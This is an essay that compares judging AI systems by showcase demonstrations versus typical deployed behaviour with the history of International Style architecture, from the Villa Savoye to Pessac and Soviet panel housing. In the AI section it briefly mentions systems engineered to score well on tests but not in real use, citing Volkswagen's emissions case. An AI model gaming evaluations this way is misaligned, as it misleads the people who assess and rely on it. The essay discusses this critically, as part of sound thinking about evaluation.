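# Showcase and standard product: judging AI systems by typical deployed behaviour, with the International Style as a comparison

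## The question, and the two things being compared

An AI system's typical deployed behaviour is how it behaves across its actual uses, with common uses counting for more than rare ones. This can differ a good deal from the system's best work, which companies tend to feature in their announcements, and from its worst, which newspapers tend to report. A buyer or regulator has to decide which of these to judge the system by and what evidence they need, because a demonstration, a scandal, a test score and a record of everyday use give information about different things.

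Architecture had a version of this problem in the twentieth century. The International Style was a plain, flat-roofed, often glass-walled architecture that began in Europe in the 1920s. Historians tell its story largely through celebrated buildings such as Le Corbusier's Villa Savoye, a private house outside Paris, but most people met the style in a standard block of flats or offices. The villa and a selected AI demonstration are both *showcases*, examples chosen because they are impressive. The block is a *standard product*, the version that builders or companies make in large numbers and that most people meet. The comparison is useful mainly because residents, engineers and historians have had decades to find out how the buildings turned out, and nobody has had that long with current AI.

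### The International Style

The name "International Style" took hold in 1932, when the Museum of Modern Art in New York held an exhibition of modern architecture. Two of its organisers, the historian Henry-Russell Hitchcock and Philip Johnson, who ran the museum's architecture department, wrote a book to go with it. Hitchcock had already used the phrase in 1929, as the translator Claude Massu notes in the preface to *Le Style international* (2001), the book's French edition.

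The book reduced the style to three principles. One is volume rather than mass. A skeleton of steel or reinforced concrete carries the weight of the building, so the outer wall no longer has to, and the architect can treat it as a thin skin around a space. The exhibition catalogue, Barr, Johnson and Hitchcock's *Modern Architecture* (1932), spells out the practical consequences: no mouldings, and windows and doors flush with the wall so that the surface looks flat and light. Another principle is regularity in place of symmetry. A classical façade balances two halves around a centre line and has a base, a middle and a cornice. In the new style identical floors and windows simply repeat, and a door or a stair tower goes wherever the plan needs it. Finally, architects were to add no ornament and to rely on materials and proportions for their effect. (The catalogue has four principles, because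 it treats flexibility of planning separately.)

These rules are about appearance, but they suited factories. Factories can make repeating frames and windows in bulk, and bare walls need no carving. Much of Europe was short of housing after the First World War. According to *The International Style*, The Art Story's online history of the movement, the new materials had a critical advantage there because industry could mass-produce them and crews could put them up quickly. Le Corbusier had already patented a set of prototype houses in 1914, with concrete columns holding up wide floors and the façades left free.

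The same hope appears throughout the catalogue. Barr and colleagues called low-rent housing the most urgent problem on show, and presented a model of an estate by the German architect Otto Haesler as proof that the style's "economy, adaptability and beauty" were as clear in cheap housing as in costly buildings. A museum model is decent evidence of what an architect intends, but poor evidence of what a flat will cost or what it will be like to live in. The catalogue has better evidence of repetition in the forty filling stations that the Standard Oil Company of Ohio was building from the designs of one small firm, Clauss and Daub.

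The International Style had cheap and expensive versions from the beginning. The catalogue lists painted stucco or tile as the usual outer surface, and aluminium, marble or granite for more expensive buildings. Hitchcock and Johnson wrote that stucco tends to crack and streak, and that a painted coat is even less likely to keep its original surface and colour, although the flaws show less on a very large building. A reader in 1932 could have worked out that two buildings following the same three principles might look quite different after twenty years.

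After 1945, large American practices such as Skidmore, Owings & Merrill made the International Style the normal way to build offices. The Art Story describes the United Nations headquarters in New York, finished in 1952, as a prototype that corporations and institutions copied in the United States and elsewhere. Governments and developers used the style for reconstruction, housing and city centres through the 1950s and 1960s and into the 1970s. By the 1970s, the typical building was a rectangular tower with a grid of windows. Canada had a building boom and few restrictions on big projects, and its developers built glass boxes everywhere. Place de Ville in Ottawa, three glass towers by the developer Robert Campeau, is a typical example.

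In a 2016 article on the ideal and the utilitarian in the International Style, the art historian Ekaterina Vasileva pointed out that the label covers both key monuments of the century and the mass-produced buildings of the same years, so it is not obvious which a statement about "the style" refers to. One critic might judge the style by the monuments, a small number of buildings by gifted architects who often had generous clients. Another might judge it by the thousands of standard blocks, many of them built on tight budgets by people who are now forgotten. The two critics could reach opposite verdicts on the style even if they agreed about every individual building.

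The group's boundaries are also unclear. General accounts sometimes list Frank Lloyd Wright's Fallingwater among the style's monuments, but Hitchcock and Johnson left Wright out of their book because they considered him too individualistic. Massu notes that after the war people also applied the label to buildings that do not meet the three principles at all.

Hitchcock and Johnson put most ordinary buildings in a separate category. They argued that a minimal dwelling has such a simple function that it belongs to "building" and suits standardisation, while a whole estate involves enough free choices that it can become "architecture". Places Journal's *German Lessons* describes a similar division in the museum's later exhibitions, which treated modern housing as "sociological" and modern architecture as "aesthetic", in Hitchcock's words. Criticising a 1939 show on public housing, Hitchcock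 asked for a companion show about architectural excellence, but conceded that rent level, subsidy and location were "possibly more valid criteria". His concession shows the problem with this division, because if critics judge the showcases by beauty and the standard product by rent, they never compare the two on the same scale.

### Models and deployed systems

The standard product is harder to observe in AI than in architecture, where anyone can walk past an ordinary building. A *model* is a very large set of numbers that a company has adjusted by training on data, together with the rules for computing an output from an input. Users almost always interact with a *deployed system*, which is the model plus the settings, instructions, tools, filters and routing around it.

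When someone asks a chatbot about a medicine, the software may first choose which of several models gets the question, a step called routing. It places the company's instructions ahead of the user's words. A setting limits how much the model can reason before it answers. The model may or may not have web search to check a dose. A filter may then inspect the draft answer and block it. Changing any of these can change the answer, even when the model stays the same.

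Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that AI systems rarely consist of one model working alone, and that a failure can come from the data collection or from the way the parts fit together. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, therefore gives a narrow view of how the whole system behaves. Makers can also engineer a good result. The paper's example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars kept their emissions down in the official test but not on the road. Other problems arise only after release, because the public finds uses that the designers had not planned for. The paper's example here is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users steered into abusive posts within a day of its launch in 2016.

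This position paper gives reasons to expect a gap between test and use, but does not measure the gap for any particular product. Vadlamani and colleagues also conclude that company staff, outside researchers and ordinary users each have an incomplete view. A company's own staff can inspect the model and its training data, outside researchers mostly have to send inputs and read the outputs, and ordinary users run into failures that no controlled test had found.

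The *default configuration* is what a user gets without changing any settings. It is often not the strongest available. The strongest model needs more computing power and usually more time, so companies tend to charge extra for it or limit how much each customer can use it. More than a billion people now use AI, but probably only a small share run the strongest configuration, given the price and the wait. A researcher using it and a student using a free app can therefore both describe "the same" AI honestly and still contradict each other.

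The parallel with architecture is limited in two ways. A villa and a housing slab are separate objects, whereas an AI demonstration and the default configuration may run on the same model. The gap between them can be a single setting, and a user can sometimes close it by paying more or choosing from a menu, which a tenant could not do with a flat. A company can also alter a deployed system overnight, while buildings change slowly, so even careful evidence about last spring's default may be out of date.

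### Best, typical and worst

Suppose an AI system does ten jobs and somebody marks each result out of ten. The scores, which are invented, come out like this:

10, 9, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 1

These scores could equally be tenants' marks for ten flats. The best is 10, the worst is 1, the average is 5.9, and the median (the point with half the scores on either side) is 6. Three people could read them correctly and still judge the system differently, depending on what they need. Someone who wants to know whether it can do excellent work can say yes, because a single 10 is enough to show that. Someone who would depend on it every day will find it mediocre. Someone for whom one terrible result would be a disaster should probably not use it.

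The best and worst scores depend on how many results there are, because adding results can never lower the best or raise the worst. If every job has an independent one-in-ten chance of scoring 10, ten jobs have about a 65% chance of producing at least one 10, and a hundred jobs will almost certainly produce one. A heavily used system will therefore tend to have more showpieces and more terrible failures than a little-used rival of the same typical quality. The same is true of building styles, and the International Style produced an enormous number of buildings.

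The average does not drift in this way as the numbers grow, but it means nothing until somebody specifies what population it covers and how much each member counts. Suppose the ten scores belong to ten kinds of job, half of all use falls on the kind that scored 9, and the other nine share the rest equally. The average over actual use is then about 7.3. If half of all use fell on the kind that scored 1 instead, the average would be about 3.7, even though the system had not changed.

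Vadlamani and colleagues give a realistic case in which teachers use a model to draft lesson plans, software developers use it for different work, and some kinds of task are much more likely than others to draw out bad behaviour. A single figure for, say, toxic language across all tasks partly reflects who happened to be using the system. The result also depends on the unit of counting. A slab of two hundred flats counts the same as a villa in a survey of buildings, but two hundred times as much in a survey of households. Likewise, a developer whose software sends a model thousands of requests a day is one user among many if we count users, but a large part of the traffic if we count requests.

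People can argue bitterly over which population to use even when they all accept the data. COMPAS is a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The tool's developer replied that COMPAS was calibrated across groups, meaning that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that an audit depends on its criterion, and here the criteria use different populations. The false positive rate is the proportion of people who did not reoffend that the tool had flagged, while calibration is judged by the proportion of people with the same score who reoffended.

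In their 1932 book, Hitchcock and Johnson criticized architects for designing Siedlungen, or public housing estates, for a "typical" family. They called this family a statistical monster that had no personal existence and could not defend itself against the architects' theories. They complained that Europe's functionalist architects used their annual meetings to set standards for the ideal minimum dwelling that often had little to do with how residents actually lived. Hitchcock and Johnson were not neutral, since they were promoting architects who cared more about aesthetics. But their complaint holds up, because the architects based the typical family on theory when they should have surveyed tenants. A "typical user" of AI is no better founded if nobody has checked the description against records of real use.

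## What celebrated buildings show: the 1932 exhibition and the Villa Savoye

Hitchcock and Johnson judged modern architecture by selecting buildings they admired, which the Museum of Modern Art exhibited in 1932. They had no survey of tenants to compare with the architects' "typical" family. A selection like this can be excellent evidence of what a style is capable of. How much else we can learn from it depends on who chose the buildings, what they were looking for and what they passed over.

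### Choosing the buildings

Alfred Barr, the museum's director, asked Hitchcock and Johnson to organise the exhibition, and they spent about two years collecting material in Europe, according to ArchDaily's *AD Classics*. Both men were in their twenties. About 33,000 people saw the show during its six weeks in New York, and eleven other institutions signed up to take it, including a Los Angeles department store.

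The main rooms displayed a model by each of nine architects or firms, surrounded by photographs. Barr wrote that these were the style's leading exponents, but he admitted some exceptions. He considered Frank Lloyd Wright a great architect who did not really belong to the style. He included Raymond Hood, a designer of commercial skyscrapers, as the most straightforward and open-minded of the big-city architects. The Bowman Brothers of Chicago had built very little, but Barr thought their study of steel construction might prove important. So architects could earn a place in the main rooms through influence or promise as well as finished buildings. The clients were also unusual, and the list of patrons printed by Barr and colleagues includes a duke, a viscount, a baroness and a princess.

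Another group of photographs showed how far the style had spread, with about forty buildings in fifteen countries. Well over half of the buildings dated from 1930 or 1931, so the two organisers were mostly judging work that had been through one or two winters. That was too short a time to learn how the stucco would last or whether tenants would want to stay. Almost any selection of new work has this limitation.

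Hitchcock and Johnson's omissions followed from their aims. In the catalogue's survey of world architecture, they called Albert Kahn's Detroit factories "magnificent", but the exhibition included no models or photographs of his work. It also left out flats by Hannes Meyer, Walter Gropius's successor as head of the Bauhaus design school, which Hitchcock described as deliberately devoid of aesthetic interest. Visitors could see that modern architects sometimes produced very good buildings, but could not tell how often they produced bad ones.

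The exhibition also had a housing section, and the critic Lewis Mumford wrote the catalogue essay on housing. The planners Clarence Stein and Henry Wright and the housing campaigner Catherine Bauer helped to prepare the section. Stein and Wright were not impartial, because they had planned two of the American projects it displayed, Sunnyside Gardens in Queens and the new town of Radburn in New Jersey. But unlike the main rooms, this section showed bad examples beside good ones. One pair of aerial photographs showed the tenements of the Lower East Side, labelled "slum", and the expensive apartment buildings of Park Avenue, labelled "super-slum" because they also had too little light and air.

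Unlike the rest of the catalogue, Mumford's essay relied on figures for incomes, building costs and death rates. Even at the height of American prosperity, he wrote, only a third of families had more than $2,000 a year, so about two-thirds could not pay for housing that met a decent minimum. He estimated that a row house was 22 to 24 per cent cheaper to build than a comparable detached one. Even with such savings, cheap loans and limited profits, he reckoned, 56 per cent of the population would need a public subsidy to get new homes. Mumford also pointed to the low death rates of English garden cities. That argument is weaker, because he did not show that their residents were otherwise similar to people elsewhere, but it is at least evidence about how residents fared, which the main rooms did not offer.

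Later readers mostly forgot this half of the exhibition. Hitchcock and Johnson's book, which dealt with the style as a whole, became more popular than the catalogue, which went architect by architect and gave housing its own chapter. Few photographs of the rooms survive, and many historians used the book as a guide to what the rooms had contained. They came to remember a show about aesthetics, although the first model visitors saw was an unbuilt proposal by Howe and Lescaze for affordable housing on the Lower East Side. The selection had therefore narrowed twice, once when the organisers chose the exhibits and again when readers treated the book as a record of the exhibition.

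### The Villa Savoye

Le Corbusier's model in the main rooms was of the Villa Savoye, at Poissy, about thirty kilometres from central Paris. His clients were Pierre Savoye, who had co-founded an insurance company, and his wife Eugénie. Inexhibit's *Le Corbusier* says that they approached Le Corbusier and his cousin and partner Pierre Jeanneret in the spring of 1928 and left the two architects largely free to design the house as they wished. Eugénie did send a list of requirements that June, asking for hot and cold water, gas, electricity, central heating, and a house that the family could extend later without damaging it. The last requirement is hard to reconcile with the design they got, because its effect depends on a complete, closed box.

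Le Corbusier used the commission to demonstrate his "five points" of a new architecture, which all follow from letting a concrete frame carry the building:

- Thin columns, called pilotis, lift the house off the ground.
- Inside walls can go wherever the architect wants them, because they hold nothing up.
- The outer walls are equally free.
- Windows can therefore run in a long horizontal strip.
- The flat roof becomes a terrace or garden.

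Cars drove in under the house, and their turning circle set the curve of the ground-floor wall. A ramp led from the entrance hall up through the living floor to the roof.

This freedom was expensive. The estimate in February 1929 was about half a million francs, excluding the lodge and grounds, and changes during construction helped push the cost to about 900,000. The builders handed the house over in the summer of 1931, less than a year before the New York exhibition opened.

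Le Corbusier also designed a small gardener's lodge at the gate. Fondation Le Corbusier's *Villa Savoye and Gardener's Lodge* describes it as the archetype of the minimum dwelling that he and Jeanneret proposed to an international congress of architects in 1929. The lodge follows the same formal principles as the villa, which the foundation takes as a sign that he wanted an architecture without social distinctions. The architects first planned a double lodge but cut it to a single one to save money. The estate therefore had a prototype for a standard product as well as a showcase, but only the showcase became famous.

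Most people first saw the villa in black-and-white photographs, which didn't show the colours Hitchcock admired in the catalogue: dark green below and cream above, with chocolate window frames and pale rose and blue on the roof. Aggregate's *The Labor of Albert Kahn* treats mass-produced photographs of modern buildings as how architecture first became industrialised. In that sense the villa was mass-produced, but only in photographs. A reader can judge a house's proportions fairly well from a good photograph, but can't tell whether the house leaks.

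*La Villa Savoye after Le Corbusier, une Longue Histoire* (Caccia Gherardini and Olmo, 2015) dates the first signs of construction defects to 1931–32 and describes a correspondence between Eugénie Savoye and Le Corbusier about the house's "imperfections". Rain came through the roof each autumn. Le Corbusier had left out the downpipes and sills that would have interrupted the smooth walls, so overflowing water stained and eroded them. Cracks also appeared. In October 1937, six years after the builders had left, Eugénie Savoye wrote to him that the house was uninhabitable, told him to repair it and raised the possibility of legal action. The family went on using the house until 1940, so she may have called it uninhabitable partly to put pressure on him.

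The German army requisitioned the villa in 1940, and American troops occupied it later in the war. Both left it badly damaged. The Savoyes returned afterwards but soon gave up the house, and in 1958 the town of Poissy expropriated the estate, planning to build a secondary school there. The historian G. E. Kidder Smith warned Sigfried Giedion, one of modern architecture's most influential supporters, that demolition was close. Le Corbusier sent several telegrams in February 1959, and architects including Ludwig Mies van der Rohe joined the campaign. André Malraux, the culture minister and a friend of Le Corbusier, took up the case. The French state bought the villa in 1962, although the school had taken all but 2.5 of its roughly 17 acres. According to Fondation Le Corbusier, the villa was formally listed as a historic monument in December 1965, four months after the architect's death. Caccia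 Gherardini and Olmo date its recognition as a monument to 1962.

The campaigners relied on photographs as well. In 1966 Arthur Drexler of the Museum of Modern Art hung large prints of the new villa beside prints of the ruin in an exhibition called *Destruction by Neglect*. The contrast is painful, but before-and-after photographs cannot show how much of the damage came from neglect and how much from bad detailing. Drexler blamed neglect in his title. Neglect and two military occupations did a lot of harm, but the first defects appeared while the owners were living there and complaining.

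Repairs went on for decades. In the 1960s workmen replaced the wooden window frames with painted aluminium. In the 1980s officials rejected a smooth wall coating, mainly because of its cost, and chose a textured one that also made the uneven masonry less visible. According to a 1990 study, the villa was still in an appalling state, and some earlier repairs had sped up its decay. UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2016, along with sixteen other works by Le Corbusier in seven countries. The house that visitors now admire is partly the result of long, publicly funded maintenance, which few ordinary blocks of the same age can expect.

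### What one house can prove

The villa showed that an architect could build this form, with a whole storey of rooms and an open terrace inside a box on thin columns. One example is enough to prove this, even though the villa later leaked.

The villa also proved that such a building could move people, though mostly architects and critics. Inexhibit likens an architect's visit to a pilgrimage. The critic Colin Rowe compared the villa with Palladio's Renaissance villas in 1947, and architects in several countries campaigned to save it. We can infer little from their admiration about what an insurance clerk's family would have thought of living there.

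The letters suggest that the villa did not work well as a house. But a critic who condemned all flat roofs because of Eugénie Savoye's complaints would be generalising from a single house, and so would an admirer who inferred from the photographs that modern houses are beautiful. Caccia Gherardini and Olmo claim more broadly that construction defects were more or less constant in Le Corbusier's work. If they are right, the leaks at Poissy were not just bad luck, but the claim still covers only one architect, and a rather experimental one.

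The villa also did not show that anyone could repeat it cheaply. Testing that would have meant building several with ordinary contractors at a fixed price and then waiting some years. Hitchcock's judgements in the catalogue suggest that talent for expensive houses did not carry over to low-cost housing, or the other way round. He thought that only Mies could compare with Le Corbusier in expensive houses. Yet he suspected that Le Corbusier was less suited to low-cost housing than Gropius or the estate designer Otto Haesler, and he rated Le Corbusier's estate at Pessac, near Bordeaux, below the Dutch and German work for efficiency. He said Gropius could raise ordinary building to fine architecture but was not assured enough as an artist to produce architecture for its own sake. If Hitchcock was right, a city building housing estates would have done better to hire Gropius or Haesler than the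 designer of the best villa.

### Genius and bureaucracy

Hitchcock's catalogue entry on the villa ends by conceding that much modern building, particularly housing, had to be impersonal to the point of anonymity, though there was also room for genius. Fifteen years later he developed this remark into a theory in "The Architecture of Bureaucracy and the Architecture of Genius", an essay for *The Architectural Review*. The historian Sylvia Lavin summarises its argument in *How Architecture Became Attitude*. Hitchcock thought that by 1947 there was only one "contemporary way of building", so critics could no longer praise a building for being technically up to date. Architects now differed in how they organised their work. A large group would work in bureaucratic offices, where mostly anonymous staff held back personal expression to get results quickly. A smaller group would work as individuals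 and aim to be as imaginative as possible. Hitchcock thought a city needed both, and he reserved museums, libraries and monuments for the geniuses.

Albert Kahn's firm was Hitchcock's main example of bureaucracy. Michael Abrahamson, in *The Discreet Charm of the Bureaucratic*, quotes Hitchcock crediting its factories with "a certain rightness, straightforwardness, and cleanliness". The firm's construction documents were closer to specifications and schedules than to drawings, and the buildings made from them were gridded sheds that could hold almost any activity. Abrahamson calls the firm Hitchcock's "principal villain", which seems too strong given the words he quotes. He argues more persuasively that Hitchcock found the work uninspiring because one could reasonably assess it only by quantity, which left a critic nothing to interpret.

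It is reasonable to expect different things from the two groups. A manufacturer who orders a factory needs to know in advance what he will get, and a large office with settled routines can tell him. An individual architect who aims for great expressive power takes a risk, and Hitchcock warned that the result would probably be failed monuments. A city can accept a few such failures if it occasionally gets a great library, but it can't take that risk with its schools and hospitals.

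The scheme's weakness is that it sorts buildings by who designed them and how. It classes the Villa Savoye as a work of genius, whose failures people are supposed to forgive, even though the Savoyes had to sleep there. The reliability we demand of a building should depend on what people will use it for and what happens to them if it fails, so a private house needs a sound roof whoever designs it.

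Lavin instead objects that Hitchcock treated the two categories as stable and opposed. He even used the public monuments of Nazi Germany as a warning of what could happen if collective work overrode individual work. In Lavin's account the categories mixed, as bureaucratic systems became part of the celebrated architects' work and came to require new kinds of imagination. Lavin traces this through small things that historians usually ignore, such as handrails, television antennas and logbooks. The mixing makes it hard to put a whole building or architect in one category, but it doesn't rule out separate standards, since an inspector can test a handrail for safety while a critic judges the staircase for beauty.

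Lavin also argues that attention moved to the geniuses. Architects who had to choose between being a bureaucrat and being a genius wanted to be geniuses, and within two decades more and more of them were looking for individual expression, eventually in schools, housing and hospitals too. Critics, historians and institutions concentrated on the same few people, until a subset of building came to stand for all architecture. Lavin argues from chosen cases and does not count buildings or articles, so the size of the shift is uncertain. But the direction is plausible, and it fits how the 1932 exhibition is remembered, since most people have forgotten its housing section but not the villas.

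### For and against a canon

A canon is a list of works that experts treat as the standard for everything else. Its first practical use is in teaching, because students learn a great deal by taking apart a single good example, which they can't do with an average of many buildings. Most architects who visit the Villa Savoye have already drawn it at university. Literary critics have defended similar lists, and defending a canon doesn't require keeping it fixed. F. R. Leavis, for example, held that the "great tradition" of literature always needed re-evaluating as well as upholding.

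Exemplars also give people something to aim at, so the choice of exemplar matters a lot. Mumford, who cared about mass housing, sent his readers to a small estate in Rotterdam that the Dutch architect J. J. P. Oud had designed to minimum standards on a very tight budget. Unlike a villa with a rich client and a doubled budget, an estate like that can show other cities that a good result is possible at a price they might pay.

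Showcases can also change people's minds. Hitchcock gave Gropius's buildings much of the credit for how quickly German officials converted to modern architecture. He also observed that people who found Le Corbusier's housing too aesthetic were judging it by standards from Le Corbusier's own early studies. Barr thought that exhibitions had perhaps changed American architecture more than any other factor in the previous forty years.

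Barr's examples are less encouraging than his claim. The Chicago world's fair of 1893 spread a taste for classical colonnades, which, to Barr's regret, soon became the official style for public buildings in the United States. After the Paris exposition of decorative arts in 1925, American architects covered their buildings with zigzags and chevrons, and Barr complained that "modernistic" design had become merely another way to decorate surfaces. In both cases architects copied what they could see. They could easily do the same with the International Style, since a strip window is easier to copy from a photograph than a method of keeping the rain out, especially when the original building leaked.

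In *Canons in Crossfire*, the critic Charles Jencks objects to the canon as a description of history. He writes that a "great white canon" of abstract buildings causes "mental snow-blindness", so that people believe in a single modernism even while they dismiss the idea as absurd. As a student he wrote a paper arguing that each historian of modernism restored some of what the previous one had cut out and then added a new bias. He suggests that most architecture comes from people who are not architects or from impersonal processes such as building regulations and mass housing. He guesses that the share is 80 per cent, and puts a question mark after the figure.

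Jencks's remedy is a much larger map of the twentieth century, with about 400 designers in six traditions. It is probably fairer to architects than a canon of white villas, and he admits his bias in ranking Antoni Gaudí level with Le Corbusier. But the big corporate modernists, who by his account built far more than the other schools, appear small on the map because he did not think them very creative. Adding names to a canon still doesn't weight buildings by how many people have to use them.

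## What ordinary buildings show: residents, surveys and measurements

A few years before the Villa Savoye, Le Corbusier tried to build cheap houses from standard parts at Pessac, a suburb of Bordeaux. We know about life in the villa mainly from the letters of one unhappy family. At Pessac, about fifty households lived in variations of the same design and altered their houses for forty years before a researcher asked them about it.

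### Pessac as planned and as built

The client, Henry Frugès, owned a sugar refinery and wanted a garden suburb for its workers. According to Steadman's *Life is always right*, Frugès told Le Corbusier to treat Pessac as a laboratory for low-cost housing and to "break with all conventions".

Accounts disagree about how many houses the estate had. Dunod's page for *Pessac de Le Corbusier 1927-1967*, the best-known book on the estate, gives 70, but most historians give 51. The architectural historian Tim Benton explains the difference in *Pessac and Lège Revisited* (2004), which draws on the surviving plans and letters. The full scheme had 130 to 134 houses in four sectors. Two of those sectors were originally to have 70 houses between them, but cuts reduced that to 53, and the builders finished 51. The other two sectors never went ahead. A bomb destroyed one house in 1942, leaving 50. Visitors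 may count a few more, because a'urba, the Bordeaux planning agency, includes three later houses within the estate's present boundary.

Le Corbusier put the houses together from five-metre squares and half-squares, and compared the process to playing dominoes. He used the same units for terraces, detached houses and three-storey pairs that local people called skyscrapers. He wanted to use a single type of steel window, 2.5 metres wide, for most openings, either alone or in pairs. Frugès also spent more than 100,000 francs on machines that sprayed concrete, and Benton reckons that it would have taken many hundreds of houses to justify the expense.

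Little of this worked as intended. The first batch of windows was six centimetres too tall, and two 2.5-metre windows would not fit side by side in a five-metre opening. In 1925 Le Corbusier was so unhappy with the workmanship that Frugès had to bring in a crew from Paris. The new crew used the concrete sprayer for little more than garden walls. They built the house walls from blocks made on the site, then smoothed the render by hand to get the precise, machine-made look that Le Corbusier wanted. In photographs, the finished houses would have looked as if they had been built by the industrial method that the builders had given up.

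Le Corbusier promoted the project with a figure of 10,000 to 12,000 francs a house. When he and Frugès later had to agree on costs to settle the architects' fees, they arrived at 56,600 to 74,500 francs a house including land, and Frugès's own estimate was higher. Cantero (2025), in *Lived-In Doubles*, puts the cost at about twice that of comparable traditional homes. Pessac was supposed to demonstrate a good house at a low price, and it never did. That failure doesn't prove that mass production of houses was a bad idea, since 51 houses of several different types are hardly mass production.

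Le Corbusier was delighted with the Cité Frugès. In May 1926 he wrote to his mother that he was amazed to see "an absolutely new, unprecedented architectural phenomenon", in a letter quoted on Fondation Le Corbusier's *Cité Frugès (Workers' Housing Estate)*. A government minister inaugurated the estate that June, arriving with a private railway carriage full of guests, and the builders painted the houses for the occasion. Local people were less impressed and called it the Moroccan quarter, and Frugès's workers refused to move in. By July 1928 Frugès had sold no houses and rented out only four, even though he kept lowering the price. Sales picked up only after a 1928 law offered cheap housing loans to people on low incomes.

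The houses had no running water at first, so the fact that they stood empty is weak evidence that people disliked modern architecture. The town and Frugès were in a dispute over roads and drains that Benton says lasted ten years. Cantero dates the water connection to 1929. On either account, a family looking at a house in 1927 had a strong reason to turn it down, whatever they thought of flat roofs. Hitchcock wrote in 1929 that the houses were uncomfortable for the low-paid employees they were meant for. Hardly any employees had lived in them by then, so he was relying on plans and a visitor's impressions, though he may have been right.

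### Forty years of alterations

Once people moved in at Pessac, they put pitched roofs over the flat ones, walled in terraces and garages, repainted the façades and built sheds. According to Yiannoudes (2015), in *Actor-networks in Le Corbusier’s housing project at Pessac*, they narrowed half of the original wide windows. Some also cut openings in the curved storerooms, one of Le Corbusier's favourite features from the street, because they were dark inside.

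Alterations are useful evidence because they take money and effort, and because a researcher can see them from the street on every house, including the houses of people who would never answer a questionnaire. But they don't show why residents made them, so somebody had to ask.

Philippe Boudon, an architect by most accounts (though Steadman calls him a sociologist), did so in the 1960s. *Hablar para habitar*, by the same Cantero, writing as Cantero Vinuesa (2022), describes his method most fully. The estate had 174 residents, and Boudon and his colleagues interviewed about forty. They chose people to cover different house types, altered and unaltered houses, owners and tenants, newcomers and long-standing residents, and families of different sizes. The first interviews lasted about an hour and a half each, and a later round was shorter and included more people. The team taped everything and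 used no fixed list of questions, because they were afraid of leading residents towards their own theories. They had hoped to speak to more people, but residents lost interest as the novelty wore off.

This method helped Boudon find reasons he had not thought of. He had assumed that owners altered their houses in reaction to standardisation, to make identical buildings look personal. But some of the earliest residents told him they had no objection to standardisation and had made changes to bring out qualities their houses already had. Residents hardly mentioned standardisation, although Le Corbusier considered it one of the most important things about the project. They did complain that parts of the houses were illogical or impractical.

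The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common each reason was. Boudon's team spoke to 40 people out of 174, which is a large share, but they picked people for variety, and only some of those they approached were willing to talk. Percentages calculated from the interviews would therefore be misleading. The interviews also took place too late to include anyone who had disliked the houses enough to leave.

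Boudon interpreted many of the changes as a return to local style, with owners remaking Le Corbusier's boxes to look more like the traditional small house of Bordeaux. In 1970 a French research centre for architecture and construction re-examined the alterations and found more practical reasons, which Steadman summarises. People added pitched roofs because the flat ones leaked, as the Villa Savoye's did. They changed the size of the windows because Le Corbusier's design was standard only at Pessac. When a window rusted or broke, the owner had to pay for a special order or alter the opening to fit a size that shops sold.

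The practical explanation seems better for roofs and windows, and Boudon's interviews partly support it, since Cantero reports that residents talked about weatherproofing as well as privacy and custom. But it can't explain decorative window boxes, which don't keep rain out. Even if a leak prompted an owner to work on the roof, local taste could explain the choice of tiles. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know which roofs leaked before their owners covered them, and whether owners of dry houses covered theirs too.

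### Was it a merit that people could change the houses?

Critics used photographs of the altered houses as proof that Pessac had failed, and often cited it alongside Pruitt-Igoe, the demolished housing project in St Louis. Boudon, however, called the alterations "a positive and not a negative consequence" of the original design, because the houses had given people room to meet their needs and even to discover what they were.

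The plans support what he said. As at the Villa Savoye, the concrete frame allowed most of the inside walls to go anywhere, and residents moved them. Le Corbusier had also left the purpose of several rooms vague. Yiannoudes lists entrance halls that became bedrooms and offices, and garages that became kitchens, workshops and wine stores. One owner who had never heard of Le Corbusier removed a previous occupant's partitions to get more light and space, and ended up restoring the original plan.

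The American critic Ada Louise Huxtable visited the Quartiers Modernes Frugès in 1981 expecting a slum and found "a very pleasant place to be". She credited the solid structure, the layout and the gardens, which had survived fifty years of amateur improvements, in an article reprinted in Purple Diary's *A visit to the “Quartiers Modernes Frugès” housing development* (2016). The few residents she spoke to seemed content. This is one informed visitor's impression on a sunny January day, so it is weaker evidence than Boudon's tapes, but it counts against the claim that the estate was a ruin.

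Le Corbusier's view of the alterations changed over time. After a visit in June 1931, he wrote a furious letter to one of the residents, Frugès's former engineer, who had let owners fill in the open arches and paint wisteria on the walls, and called it a real horror. In the 1960s he looked at pictures of the alterations and said that life is always right and the architect wrong, which people now quote as a motto of humility.

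Boudon and Huxtable are partly right to credit the estate's adaptability, but that shouldn't excuse the leaks. A count of "alterations" includes both owners who get extra use from the design by converting a garage into a workshop and owners who pay for a second roof to correct a fault in it. A fair assessment of the estate has to count these separately.

Since the 1970s, Pessac has been returning to its original appearance. An engineer restored his house in 1973, officials listed the house as a historic monument in 1980, and strict rules now discourage new alterations across the estate. Most of the estate looks much as it did in 1926. It has a museum and weekend tours, and Steadman cites one historian's impression that residents have retreated indoors to avoid the crowds. Pessac has become a showcase, and the loss of the altered houses is removing the evidence of what people wanted from them.

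### Standard series and concrete panels

Fifty houses is a small number, and owners of detached or terraced houses have freedoms that tower tenants lack. The Soviet Union is the largest example of building blocks of flats from standard designs.

A *series* is a set of building designs that share one structural system and a small range of flat layouts. The basic unit is usually a section, meaning a staircase with the flats that open off it. Planners lengthen a block by adding sections and make it taller by adding floors. They can also turn it to suit the site and change minor finishes without designing a new building.

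The most common version used large concrete panels. A factory cast each panel as a room-sized piece of wall or floor, with any window opening already in it. Lorries brought the panels to the site, a crane lifted them into position, and workers joined the steel fixings at the edges and filled the gaps. Most of the slow, skilled work happened indoors, where weather couldn't delay it, and the crew on site repeated the same few operations.

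In 1948, Moscow had a four-storey house with a frame and panels. From 1950, builders in Magnitogorsk left out the frame and let the panels hold each other up. This saved material but went against the International Style's principle that walls should not carry the building. Residents could not simply remove an inside wall, as residents at Pessac could, because the flat above might be resting on it. The blocks had the style's plain surfaces and repeated windows without the freedom that the concrete frame was supposed to bring.

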